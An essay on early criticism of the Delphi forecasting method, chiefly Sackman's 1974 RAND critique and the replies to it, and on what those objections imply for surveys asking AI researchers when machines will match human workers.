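# Early Criticism of the Delphi Method and Its Bearing on Surveys of AI Experts

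## The Delphi method and the surveys of AI researchers

The Delphi method collects expert judgement through repeated rounds of anonymous questionnaires. Between rounds, the organiser shows the panel a summary of the group's answers. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, devised the method after the Second World War. Planners in government and business took it up in the 1960s, mainly to forecast technology. In *Delphi Assessment*, a report that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) judged the standard form of the method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

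His objections apply to more than the Delphi method. Anyone who asks specialists to predict when an event will happen has to write a question that they all interpret the same way and decide who counts as a specialist. Organisations that now survey AI researchers about when machines will outperform human workers face the same difficulties, though they usually do not use Delphi.

### How a Delphi study runs

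Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, presented the method as a way to fix the problems of committees. Psychologists had found that a group's opinion tends to follow whichever member talks most, and that a person's influence on the group has no significant correlation with their competence. Committees also produce a lot of irrelevant talk, which Dalkey called noise, and reward compromise. RAND used anonymity to counter the dominant talker. It used controlled feedback to reduce noise, with the organiser deciding what passes between panelists. A statistical index, normally the median, replaced the negotiated verdict. The panel did not have to agree, and Dalkey regarded a remaining spread of opinion in the last round as the normal outcome.

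The organiser begins by choosing a panel. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, admitted that this is complicated even when the field is well defined, and suggested judging candidates by their standing among peers, years of experience, access to relevant information or self-rated competence. Panels usually have 15 to 35 people, according to Theodore Gordon's *The Delphi Method*, a later guide by one of the method's first users. Gordon warns against treating a panel this small as a statistical sample, since its answers do not predict what a larger population, or even another panel, would say.

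Each panelist then receives a questionnaire made up of items, an item being a single question or event description. A forecasting item typically asks for a year. An invented example shows what the organiser does with the answers. Seven panelists say when they expect some machine to exist, and a round later they answer again:

| | Seven answers, in order | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
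|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 1975, 1980, 1985, 1990, 2000, 2020, 2050 | 1980 | 1990 | 2020 |
| Round two | 1980, 1982, 1985, 1990, 1995, 2005, 2050 | 1982 | 1990 | 2005 |

The median is the middle answer, with three panelists on either side. The quartiles are the second and sixth answers, and the interquartile range between them holds the middle half of the panel. After round one, the organiser sends everybody these three dates (1980, 1990 and 2020) and invites them to reconsider. Four of the seven panelists change their answers, all towards the median. The interquartile range shrinks from 40 years to 23, while the median stays at 1990. The panel now looks much surer of 1990, although between the rounds the panelists have learned only what the others think.

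Olaf Helmer, one of the method's originators, described in *Analysis of the Future* (1967) how the later rounds treat outlying answers. A panelist whose second answer lies outside the interquartile range of the first round must give a reason for it. In the invented panel, only the person who stuck to 2050 has to do so. Helmer observed that this requirement moved people without strong convictions towards the median, while those who thought they had a good argument kept their date and defended it. In the third round, the panel sees the new median and range with a summary of the reasons for extreme answers, and anyone still outside the range must explain why the opposing case did not persuade them. The fourth questionnaire gives the panel those criticisms and a last chance to revise. The organiser reports the median of the final answers as the group's view. The answers do not always converge.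 In a few of RAND's cases they clustered around two dates, which Helmer took as a possible sign that two camps were working from different data or interpreting the same data differently.

Delphi studies varied, so Sackman defined the version he was criticizing, which he called conventional Delphi. It was a structured questionnaire that panelists answer anonymously over two or more rounds, with statistical feedback at each repetition and no face-to-face discussion. In his description, the director of the study may write the items or let the panel propose them, chooses how much of the panelists' reasoning to pass on, and decides when further rounds are no longer worthwhile.

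### From RAND to hundreds of studies

Sackman dated the technique to the late 1940s. The first experiment that Brown described took place in the early 1950s, and RAND released it for open publication about ten years later. Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut a country's munitions output by a set amount. They answered five questionnaires at roughly weekly intervals, with interviews after two of them. The largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest at the start and about three times the smallest by the end. Gordon recalls that RAND also tried to pool the tips of horse-racing handicappers, whose forecasts could be checked within a day. The method's name, taken from the Greek oracle, began as a joke.

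*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) made the method famous with a forecast of the world up to fifty years ahead. Gordon and Helmer set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. They approached about 150 people. Eighty-two answered at least one questionnaire, and 42 of those were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart.

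The science panel shows how much the organisers did between rounds. The first questionnaire contained no dates and asked panelists to list inventions that they considered both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The organisers reduced the lists to 49 items. In the second round, each panelist assigned probabilities for every item to a series of time intervals, and Gordon and Helmer used these to calculate the year by which that panelist gave the item a 50 per cent chance. They declared a reasonable consensus on 10 items and asked only for objections to those. From the other 39 they picked 17 that they thought worth pursuing, reworded some of them, and sent all 17 out again.

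One of the 17 was chemical control over hereditary defects. The panel's median date moved from 1993 to 2000 and stayed there, while the interquartile range narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1989–2015 and then to 1990–2010. A minority held out for a later date or for never, arguing that the treatment would have to reach the embryo at an inaccessible stage. Across all the items the panels answered more than once, the median ratio of the final interquartile range to the original was almost exactly five eighths.

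Gordon and Helmer were cautious about what had caused the narrowing, because people had joined and left the panels between rounds and the wording of some items had changed. One item about artificial intelligence illustrates the problem. It asked the automation panel when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. Helmer used this item in 1967 to explain the Delphi procedure. He reported that the first answers ran from 1975 to 2100 and that the final median was 1990, with the middle half of the panel between 1985 and 2000. He presumed that convincing arguments had brought the panel together. But the 1964 report gives the same item as an example of what better wording could do. The organisers had replaced a vaguer description of the machine with the IQ test, and had then added a parenthesis to say that "comprehend" meant only the ability to answer printed questions. Some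 panelists may have changed their minds and others may simply have found out what they were being asked, but the published medians and ranges don't distinguish the two.

Other organisations soon copied the exercise. At the technology company TRW, 27 technologists produced a list of about 400 events they expected within twenty years. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, had its panel divide an imaginary ten billion dollars among proposed reforms of American education. By 1974, Sackman wrote, organisations in the United States and abroad had published hundreds of Delphi studies. The method had reached Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan, and its subjects had grown to include human values and the quality of life.

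RAND reviewed the Delphi method, its own invention, because Barry Boehm, a computer scientist, was convinced that a review was long overdue. The Air Force paid for it under Project RAND, its standing research contract. Sackman examined about 150 studies and related publications but did not claim to have seen everything, especially the applied studies, many of which were proprietary. He reported finding no serious, in-depth critical literature to build on. His colleagues went over the draft in detail, partly in two seminars that he called lively and "adversary", and the manager who inherited the project pressed him for more balance. He stressed that the conclusions were his alone.

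### The surveys of AI researchers

In 1972, when the Delphi method was at the height of its popularity, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to reach computing with intelligence at the level of a human adult. He did not use any Delphi procedures. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, list his poll as the earliest forerunner of their own survey, followed by three small polls at conferences between 2006 and 2011.

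Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers then at Oxford, sent their questionnaire between November 2012 and May 2013 to about 550 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. They received 170 responses. For the central question, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist. Müller and Bostrom coined this term to avoid the associations of existing ones, and defined it as a machine able to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

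The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). It has fielded the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The 2022 edition had 738 respondents, according to the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The preprint of that paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported 2,778 respondents for the 2023 edition, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. Katja Grace wrote on 30 July 2025 that the results of the 2024 survey should be out soon, in reply to a forum post asking for newer figures, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025).

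AI Impacts gives each ESPAI respondent one of two descriptions of the point at which machines overtake people. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It defines full automation of labour (FAOL) as the point when, for every occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people do. Respondents asked about HLMI are told to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. The two descriptions look nearly equivalent, but the dates at which the 2023 survey put the chance of each at 50% are nearly seventy years apart.

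ESPAI uses the same term, HLMI, as Müller and Bostrom, but its definition is much more demanding. Müller and Bostrom required a machine as good as a typical person in most professions, regardless of cost. ESPAI requires a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A date from one survey therefore can't be used to check a date from the other.

Neither survey is a Delphi study, because neither showed respondents a summary of the group's answers or invited them to revise their own. Müller and Bostrom's respondents filled in one web page and submitted it once. Those who had not answered after ten days received a reminder, and a second and last one ten days later. For ESPAI, AI Impacts sent each person a randomised selection of the questions in October 2023 and collected one set of answers. It then fitted a smooth probability curve to each respondent's three pairs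 of year and probability, and averaged the curves. The averaged curve is a statistical group response in Dalkey's sense, and respondents answered privately, but there was no controlled feedback. Gordon considers feedback and anonymity the two essential elements of a Delphi.

The repeated editions of ESPAI are not Delphi rounds either. Almost all the questions in 2023 were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, but AI Impacts compiled a new list of people to survey, made up of researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading venues. The forecast dates may move between editions because researchers have changed their minds or because different researchers have answered, but not because the organisers showed a panel its own median and asked it to reconsider. Sackman's criticisms of feedback therefore do not apply directly to these surveys, but his complaints about vague items, haphazard panels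 and undefined expertise do not depend on a second round.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, comes closer to the original Delphi design. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, launched it in June 2025 and planned to run it for three years with a new set of questions every month. The panel has more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, together with 60 "superforecasters", people who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. As in a Delphi study, the same people answer repeatedly and write out their reasons. At least once, the institute also used panelists' answers to write a new question, as Gordon and Helmer had done with their science panel. It asked for free-text answers about the cognitive limitations of AI and turned the most common replies into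 a forecasting question for the next wave. The waves differ from Delphi rounds, though, because panelists answered new questions each time instead of revising their earlier answers. The first wave covered AI progress in general, the second scientific discovery, and the third adoption and social impact.

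## Sackman's 1974 case against Delphi and the replies to it

Sackman classified Delphi as a questionnaire given to human subjects, with results published for planners to act on. Psychologists already had professional standards for such instruments, so he judged Delphi by them. He concluded that conventional Delphi fell short of nearly all of them, and that better execution would not help because the method's principles were at fault. He therefore argued that governments, companies and institutions should stop using it. Each step of this argument can fail separately, and Delphi's defenders objected to different ones.

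### Why Delphi might count as a test

The standards came from *Standards for Educational and Psychological Tests and Manuals*, which the American Psychological Association (APA) published in 1966. A joint committee of the APA and two national bodies for educational research and measurement had spent five years on it. The committee meant the manual to cover most published devices for "diagnosis, prognosis, and evaluation" used to make practical judgements. Sackman classed Delphi forecasts as prognosis.

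Sackman expected some practitioners to object that Delphi is not a psychological test. He answered that the manual covers sampling, controls, repeatability and checks against outside evidence, which matter in any experiment on people. Others might argue that Delphi is a tool, and that nobody repeats the research behind a tool each time they use it. He accepted this for rulers and voltmeters, but argued that a questionnaire gives dependable results only when the organiser reproduces the conditions under which its designers tested it, so every use is a new run of an experiment. Delphi's forerunners had acknowledged the experimental limits of their work. The psychologists Cantril and McGregor, who separately studied predictions of social events in 1938, both stressed how little they could generalise from their samples. Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick listed similar problems in a 1950 study that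 gave RAND some of its first ideas for Delphi.

Delphi's supporters also distinguished an attitude from an expert's opinion on a technical subject. Sackman refused to make this distinction and used "attitude" and "opinion" interchangeably, citing Anne Anastasi's standard textbook on psychological testing. Suppose a panelist answers "1990". If the answer expresses an attitude towards the future, the organiser should sample a defined population and report how answers vary with age, sex and training, as the APA committee required. If it estimates a date, it should be judged by whether the event happens around 1990, and a badly chosen panel that gets this right is better than a perfect random sample that gets it wrong. The committee's demand for evidence of validity holds in both cases, but its rules about describing populations matter much less for an estimate, except as a guide to which way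 the panel may lean.

### What the comparison with the standards established

Sackman quoted fifteen of the manual's standards, thirteen of which the committee had rated essential. Several concern the reporting of statistics. Delphi organisers rarely tested whether the difference between two forecasts was statistically significant. Their graphs of medians and quartiles may show two events years apart even though, with a small panel and a wide spread of answers, the gap could easily be due to chance. Sackman had seen only one Delphi study, by Derian and Morize in 1973, that used factor analysis, a technique that identifies items people answer in much the same pattern. Without such a check, a long questionnaire may contain many versions of one question, and readers will take each result as a separate finding.

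The committee also required test designers to state what range of situations their items represent. Sackman applied this to a widely cited 1968 Delphi study of computing by Parsons and Williams. He thought such a study should start from a systematic classification of hardware, software, communications and applications, and then show which parts of it the items covered. He rarely found this in the Delphi literature. If nobody had checked long-term predictions against later events, the committee wanted an explicit statement that their validity was undetermined. By that rule, Sackman wrote, Delphi forecasts should be presented to users as "conjectures of undetermined validity". He reported that Delphi studies similarly neglected the standards on expert qualifications, sample selection and size, and repeatability.

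Most of these standards require the organiser to test something or report it. If an organiser ignores them, readers cannot tell whether the forecast is good, though it may be. The comparison therefore supports calling Delphi "unvalidated" much better than calling it "unreliable". Sackman called it both, "in principle and probably in practice". He was more careful about the published studies. He wrote that it was "suggested, but not proven" that most of their results were unreliable and invalid, because he had not read the whole applied literature. He had argued from illustrative examples, and he asked readers to judge whether they were representative.

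Sackman repeated these caveats in the book version, *Delphi Critique* (Sackman, 1975), but stated one finding more strongly. He described the answers of laymen and experts as indistinguishable "in many cases" in the summary of the RAND report, but "in most cases" in the book.

### The ten questions

The APA standards apply to questionnaires in general, so Sackman then examined what was specific to Delphi. While reading the literature, he had listed its advantages and about 200 disadvantages, which he grouped under ten questions.

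| Question | Sackman's answer |
|---|---|
| Is Delphi's concept of the expert scientifically tenable? | No, and its claim to represent valid expert opinion is overstated |
| Do groups do better than individuals, and private answers better than meetings? | Unproven, and so is the opposite |
| Is the consensus authentic? | No, it is specious |
| Are the questions precise? | They are likely to be vague |
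| Are the responses unambiguous? | They are likely to be ambiguous |
| Are the results meaningful? | They probably compound the ambiguity |
| Does Delphi produce snap judgements or coherent forecasts? | Snap judgements, from unknown samples |
| Does anonymity strengthen accountability? | No, it reinforces unaccountability |
| Does Delphi encourage adversarial argument and exploration? | No, it discourages both |
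| Does Delphi have a critical tradition? | No, it is isolated from research on questionnaires and behaviour |

Sackman stated his claims about experts and consensus firmly but hedged those about questions, responses and results. He took no side on whether private answers are better than meetings, although RAND had built the method on the claim that they are. The lack of proof for that claim is a reason to run experiments, but it doesn't by itself justify going back to committees.

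Sackman charged that Delphi lets everybody who takes part avoid accountability. The director can disown the results as the panel's views, anonymous panelists can blame each other, and the client can claim to have followed the best advice available. Sackman called this "circular buck-passing". He allowed that democratic voting also rests on the secret ballot, and that a director may publish the panelists' names while hiding who gave which answer. He objected that when a forecast failed, nobody had put their reputation behind it. But RAND had introduced anonymity to stop reputations from deciding the outcome, so signed answers would bring back some of the influence of rank along with any gain in accountability.

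As evidence of Delphi's isolation, Sackman noted that *Psychological Abstracts*, the main index of psychological research, listed virtually no Delphi studies. He thought Delphi's organisers avoided professional standards because these would turn a cheap short cut into a slow and expensive procedure and give control to specialists in testing. Anyone could check the listings, but the motive is his inference. Even if he was right about it, the complaint is about the people who used Delphi and does not show that the method fails.

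### Reform or abandonment

Sackman considered recommending higher standards for Delphi studies, but he concluded instead that the method's assumptions were so misleading that no improvement could save it.

Most of the critics Sackman drew on wanted to reform Delphi. Pill did suggest in 1971 that a technique so reliant on intuition might belong more to metaphysics than to science. But Milkovich, Annoni and Mahoney complained in 1972 that Delphi loses valuable information because panelists cannot talk to each other, which is a reason to let them talk. Derian and Morize studied forecasts about an artificial heart and found that panelists fell into subgroups with consistent opinions. They recommended reporting how researchers, clinicians and surgeons differed instead of a single median. Bedford, who ran Delphi studies at Bell Canada, found the panelists' written comments more useful than their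 numbers. He designed a replacement called SPRITE, in which contrasting teams answer each other's arguments and nobody receives statistical feedback.

Weaver, whom Sackman considered the most thorough of the earlier critics, wanted to remove anonymity, statistical feedback and pressure towards consensus, and to have the experts meet. He believed the result would still be a variant of Delphi. Sackman replied that any resemblance to conventional Delphi would be "strictly coincidental", because anonymity, repetition and statistical feedback were what made it Delphi. By that definition, a version that repaired these three features would no longer be Delphi, so the claim that the method is beyond improvement is partly a matter of definition. Sackman applied this definition less strictly to Bedford's SPRITE, which he was willing to call a non-conventional Delphi.

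Sackman's account of the earlier critics leaves out Gordon Welty, who published *A Critique of the Delphi Technique* in 1971 and whose work would have helped his case. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) reports that Welty gave students a Delphi questionnaire that had gone to 58 senior scientists and science administrators, and found no significant differences between the two groups' judgements.

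Sackman's recommendation is weakest on what should replace Delphi. He acknowledged that he had not systematically compared Delphi with trend extrapolation, simulation, scenarios or other rivals, because the work would have been about ten times as large. Yet he urged users to replace it with "demonstrably superior" questionnaire techniques. He had shown that psychologists build better questionnaires, but not that those questionnaires produce better forecasts, and his own examples of sounder practice came from engineering. In two forecasts for NASA and the Air Force, on satellite components and long-endurance aircraft, the engineers had spelled out their assumptions and established a technical baseline before projecting forward. Sackman praised the rigour of these studies but did not report whether their forecasts came true.

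Many clients would probably not have adopted the alternatives Sackman preferred. He cited a 1970 survey of 65 corporations in which 69 per cent used expert panels of some kind, and only 26 per cent of those used Delphi. The most likely substitute for Delphi was the ordinary committee, which Delphi was designed to improve on.

Sackman also made his recommendation conditional. Institutions should drop conventional Delphi "until" its principles, methods and main applications had experimental support. He was willing to see it survive as an informal way to generate ideas, like brainstorming, provided its advocates stopped presenting its output as finished work. He mentioned a study of the social impact of multinational computer systems by Nanus, Wooten and Borko, who described their Delphi as closer to structured brainstorming than to scientific prediction.

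### The replies

OBrien reports that Helmer called Sackman's critique a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception, and that *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted a 1975 issue to responses. According to OBrien, Helmer was less defensive about the method itself. He admitted that Delphi was open to many justified criticisms and that the collection of expert judgements needed much more research.

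Helmer's case for using experts went back to his work with the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. They argued that the social sciences lack the exact laws of physics and must rely on rough generalisations that hold only in some circumstances. An expert judges when a generalisation applies by drawing on a large store of background knowledge, much of it never put into words. On this view, a planner who waits for fully tested methods will wait for ever, and should meanwhile collect expert judgement as carefully as possible. This is a real objection to the advice to drop Delphi, since the planner still has to decide, but it gives less reason to trust the forecasts. If experts cannot put their knowledge into words, nobody can inspect their reasoning, and the only way to tell whether to trust them is to compare their earlier forecasts with events, which Sackman complained that hardly anybody had done.

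Twiss, whom OBrien also cites, held that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but could not be rejected entirely, because RAND had published them. The first point is fair about the applied studies, and Sackman had conceded it in advance. The second is an odd argument in a dispute about deference to experts, and a poor one, because Sackman had presented the conclusions as his alone.

Four years after Sackman's critique, OBrien, an independent reviewer at Flinders University in South Australia, reviewed research on the use of experts, anonymity and pooled answers. He agreed with Sackman that Delphi's validity was unestablished, even though the method had by then been widely used for 25 years.

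### Measuring instrument or conversation

The most ambitious defence of Delphi rejects Sackman's initial classification of it. In *The Delphi Method*, a collection of papers by practitioners with a foreword by Helmer, Linstone and Turoff (1975) described Delphi as a way of "structuring a group communication process" to help the group deal with a complex problem. Participants get some feedback on what others have contributed, some assessment of the group's view, a chance to revise their own views and some anonymity. The description doesn't mention forecasts, experts or agreement. Linstone and Turoff listed uses such as weighing budget options, planning university curricula and setting out the arguments for and against a policy. If this is what Delphi is for, evaluating it as an aptitude test makes little more sense than evaluating a seminar as one.

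Turoff had been promoting Delphi as a general means of communication since 1971, before Sackman's 1974 report, so the idea was not just a response to Sackman's criticism. Sackman knew this, and even suggested that the originators' most significant insight may have been that scattered professionals could build up knowledge together through exchanges spaced out over time. He objected to the way they had turned these exchanges into a ritual.

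Linstone and Turoff also dismissed some criticisms as "virtual" problems, which they thought did not affect the usefulness of the technique. One was the choice of respondents, because anyone who sets up a committee or study group faces the same difficulty. But a badly chosen committee's advice is also open to doubt, and a Delphi director goes further than most committees by publishing a median and a range as the judgement of experts. Another virtual problem was treating one Delphi design as representative of all of them. Sackman had guarded against this by defining conventional Delphi and limiting his main conclusions to it.

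Linstone and Turoff's list of reasons why Delphi studies fail came close to Sackman's. Organisers impose their own view of the problem, summarise answers badly, or ignore disagreement until discouraged dissenters drop out and leave an artificial consensus. A closing chapter by Linstone adds illusory expertise, sloppy execution and overselling. Sackman thought the faults were inherent in the method, while Linstone and Turoff blamed practitioners and thought that designing a Delphi was more of an art than a science. They did not claim to have the experiments that could settle the matter. They wrote that, apart from some of Dalkey's studies at RAND, most evaluations had been by-products of practical applications, and they hoped that experimental psychologists would take more interest.

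Linstone and Turoff's description of the ordinary paper-and-pencil Delphi leaves room for Sackman's approach. They called it a combination of "a polling procedure and a conference procedure". The conference part can succeed if people understand each other better at the end, but the polling part yields numbers, and someone has to say what the numbers measure. Scheele, one of their contributors, treated reality as something that people negotiate, so his Delphis produced a shared picture with no outside fact to match. This is reasonable for his work on marketing, where the subject is how customers see a product. It does not work for the date of an invention, which no panel can settle by negotiation.

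Linstone and Turoff acknowledged that most Delphi work in 1975 was still pure forecasting, although they gave it only a small part of their book. The defence of Delphi as a form of communication applies to very little of that work. Any panelist who learned from the later rounds what RAND's IQ-test item meant did benefit from the communication, but whether the published median was a good forecast still depends on when a machine passed the test. A disclaimer like the one Nanus, Wooten and Borko wrote helps an attentive reader, but the date is easily quoted without it.

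Delphi can also fail as a conversation. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes how researchers asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The forecasts had been over-optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. One case isn't enough to condemn the method. Linstone and Turoff still held their view, and in *Delphi: A brief look backward and forward* (2011) they expected the internet to give Delphi a larger role in participation and collaboration.

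This defence helps surveys of AI researchers less than it helped Delphi. The AI Impacts surveys and Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire gave respondents no feedback, so they had no group communication to structure and shared only the polling half of Delphi. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a little closer to Delphi, but its main output is still a set of forecasts.

The organisers of an AI survey could instead present their results as a measurement of what researchers believe, and leave open whether the researchers are right. That would be a defensible reading of a median date, but it would also accept Sackman's starting point, because he applied the APA standards to surveys that measure beliefs. The organisers would then have to show whose beliefs they had sampled and whether rewording the question changes the answers.

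## Vague questions and milestones that cannot be checked

A forecasting item is well posed if everyone who answers it has the same event in mind and an impartial observer could later say when it happened. "When will man first land and walk on the moon?" meets both conditions. Sackman gave it as an example of a simple, factual item whose accuracy can be checked, and he thought most Delphi items were nothing like it.

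Panelists may disagree about a date because the item is ambiguous and they are picturing different events, or because they are picturing the same event but are uncertain when it will come. A wide interquartile range looks the same in either case. Evidence and argument can reduce uncertainty, but only rewriting the item removes ambiguity. After a rewrite, the panel may seem to agree more although nobody has learned anything about the future.

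Gordon and Helmer had this problem in 1964 with an item on drugs that control personality. They first asked the science panel about the "popular use" of such drugs, and the median date was 2050. Suspecting that panelists had interpreted this differently, they specified socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs that produce particular psychological reactions, and the median fell to 2000. For the last round they added that alcohol did not count, and the median fell to 1983. Excluding alcohol should have made the date later, if anything, so something besides the wording must have lowered the median in that round. Gordon and Helmer were unsure how much the sharper wording had moved the medians.

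Delphi's originators also admitted that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for something that would develop gradually. They considered some of this unavoidable, because precise questions need "legalistic phraseology", which puts respondents off, and they argued that other ways of consulting experts are at least as ambiguous. They believed that more careful drafting would fix much of the problem. Sackman, whose report came ten years after this admission, objected that no single sentence can describe a complex future event, however carefully drafted.

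### Inkblots

Sackman compared Delphi items with the Rorschach test, in which a psychologist shows people ten inkblots and asks what they see. People project their own experience, needs and stereotypes onto the blots. Psychologists have collected thousands of responses and published lists of the common ones, such as a butterfly, but they do not claim that the blot is a butterfly. In Sackman's view, a Delphi director who presents the panel's most popular date as the most likely one makes the mistake that these psychologists avoid.

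His main illustration was an invented item, "When will mass information utilities become commonplace?" The answer depends on what the respondent counts. It is the sixteenth century for mass-produced books, the late nineteenth century for the telephone, the 1920s for radio and the 1950s for television. A respondent who thinks of the point when computers carry more information than other media might say the mid-1970s. One who thinks of two-way computer services in the home might say the 1980s, or some time after 2000 if those services must be in popular use across the industrialised world.

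Sackman acknowledged that the example was deliberately extreme. No panelist would have answered with Gutenberg, because the question is plainly about the future. But a sensible respondent in 1974 could have chosen any of the last few readings, and those alone spread the answers over more than 25 years.

Sackman found the same trouble in a real study, Baran's 1971 survey of the market for two-way information services in the home, which he rated among the best in the Delphi literature. Baran described each of 30 services, typically in one paragraph, without specifying what equipment the services would use, how governments would regulate them, who would pay for them or how the public would learn to use them. On an item about financial transactions, the panel's first estimates of the average value ranged from one cent to 100 dollars. Sackman also quoted Thompson, who had tried Delphi on drug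 abuse and found that the experts shared neither assumptions nor a vocabulary.

A wide range of answers is weak evidence that a question is ambiguous, however, as one of Sackman's own examples shows. McGregor, in his 1938 study, asked 246 people to predict the next year's membership of the Communist Party of the United States without giving them any figures. The middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000, and only 5 per cent fell between 30,000 and 40,000. McGregor showed another 376 people the correct membership for the previous five years, and 83 per cent of them answered in that range. Sackman took this as proof that the inkblot comparison holds for numerical questions too. But party membership is a fairly definite number, and the first group's answers varied mainly because they didn't know it. The second group had the figures and mostly agreed, although the question was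 the same. Baran's panel may have disagreed because some members were thinking of bus fares and others of rent, or because nobody knew what people would use the service for.

The inkblot comparison therefore has to be made item by item. The 1964 automation panel gave a date for "education becoming a respectable leisure pastime", which is so vague that the comparison fits well. It also gave a date for a tenfold increase in investment in computers for automated process control, which an economist with the right accounts could check.

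### Who decides that an event has happened

To measure the accuracy of a forecast, Sackman wrote, someone has to stand by with a calendar and a stopwatch and record when the event occurs. He did not see how anyone could do this for "widespread use of robot services", since nobody had said how many robots, in how many homes, would make the use widespread. He contrasted such questions with the two engineering forecasts for NASA and the Air Force, in which most of the projections were numbers that a later reader could check. He called even these only initial steps towards predictions that science could verify. They also covered a narrow field. An engineer can project the performance of a satellite component from a documented baseline, but there was no comparable baseline for the social effects of automation, which many of Delphi's clients wanted to know about.

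Some Delphi practitioners wanted experts to settle whether a forecast had come true. Martino, who wrote a 1972 guide to technological forecasting, proposed going back to experts at a later date and asking them. Sackman called this "bootstrap validation". He argued that the second exercise is just another opinion poll, so the result is "opinion validated by opinion". At best it would show whether Delphi gives consistent results over time, which is reliability, not validity, because validity requires a comparison with something outside the panel.

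He was right that a panel should not judge its own forecasts, but he went too far in treating the second poll as a repeat of the first. People asked whether an event has happened can use evidence that did not exist at the time of the forecast. Courts and prize committees routinely settle questions of fact by expert judgement. The reliability of such judgements depends on whether the judges are independent of the forecasters and apply a definition fixed in advance. If the original item was vague, later judges can choose whichever reading suits them.

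In his guide to the Delphi method, Gordon looked back at the 1964 study and, after what he called a cursory review, listed forecasts that had been on target and others that had missed. He counted "more reliable weather forecasts" as a success, but the item he and Helmer had put to the panel was "reliable weather forecasts", with a median date of 1975. Forecasts only have to improve a little to become more reliable, while judging whether they are reliable requires a standard that the 1964 questionnaire did not contain. By contrast, one of the misses he listed, a world population below six billion in 2000, can be checked against a count.

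### A machine that passes an IQ test

The 1964 item closest to current questions about human-level AI concerns IQ tests. Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The upper quartile of the answers was "never", so about a quarter of the panel did not expect it at all. Gordon and Helmer then replaced this event with a score above 150 on IQ tests, and the median became 1995 and the upper quartile 2025. After they added their note on "comprehend", which also allowed for diagrams, the median fell to 1990 and the upper quartile to 2000.

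The largest change in these figures came when Gordon and Helmer replaced one event with another, though they wrote that the figures "speak for themselves". A machine can do well on printed puzzles without being the most significant intelligence on earth, so a planner worried about machines overtaking people would have learned little from a date for the IQ test. The organisers dropped the original question without answering the panel's doubts about it.

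The rewritten item is still much better than the one it replaced, and we can say roughly how it turned out. No machine in 1990 could read and answer any question an IQ test might contain, so the panel's median was too early. Current language models answer printed questions and accept diagrams, which suggests that the event took place in the 2020s. The exact year is harder to determine because IQ tests usually combine several kinds of task, and the item does not specify whether the machine must do well on all of them or only on the verbal part. Psychologists also score people against others of the same age, and a machine has no comparable age group. In addition, a model's training data may have included the test questions and their answers. An observer who accepts a verbal test and ignores the training data will choose an earlier year than one who insists on a complete and unpublished test.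 Gordon did not include the item in either of his lists.

### Six definitions of the AI milestone

Surveys and forecasting sites now ask, in several incompatible ways, about machines that match or overtake people. The table lists six of these questions. Two come from Metaculus, a public website where anyone can enter forecasts, and their dates are from the site's list of questions in late July 2026.

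| Milestone | What must be true | How anyone would settle it | Date at which the chance reaches 50%, and who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI in ESPAI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No rule | 2047; AI researchers, October 2023 |
| FAOL in ESPAI | For any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply | No rule | 2116; other researchers in the same survey |
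| HLMI as Müller and Bostrom defined it | A machine can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human | No rule | 2040; four groups of experts, 2012–13 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of named tests, including a conversation test and a school mathematics exam | Published criteria, applied by the site | August 2028; about 1,800 forecasters |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | One system passes harder tests, including a long adversarial conversation and the assembly of a model car | Published criteria, applied by the site | October 2032; about 1,900 forecasters |
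| AGI in LEAP | A commercial system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | More than half the panel agrees | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100; April–May 2026 |

The dates in the column do not form a trend or a range of expert opinion. They come from published AI researchers, conference participants, forecasting enthusiasts and an invited panel, who answered in different years, and the organisations combined the answers in different ways. AI Impacts has also run a later survey than the one shown.

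Müller and Bostrom wanted a definition based on what a machine does, because people dispute what intelligence is. They avoided "human-level" because the phrase is elusive and provokes resistance, and they wanted respondents to be able to start without a long explanation. They later thought they should perhaps have specified what they meant by "most" professions. If an economy had ten professions and one of them employed 60 per cent of all workers, the definition could be read to fit either a machine that mastered only that profession, which is the job most people have, or a machine that mastered only the other nine, which are most of the professions.

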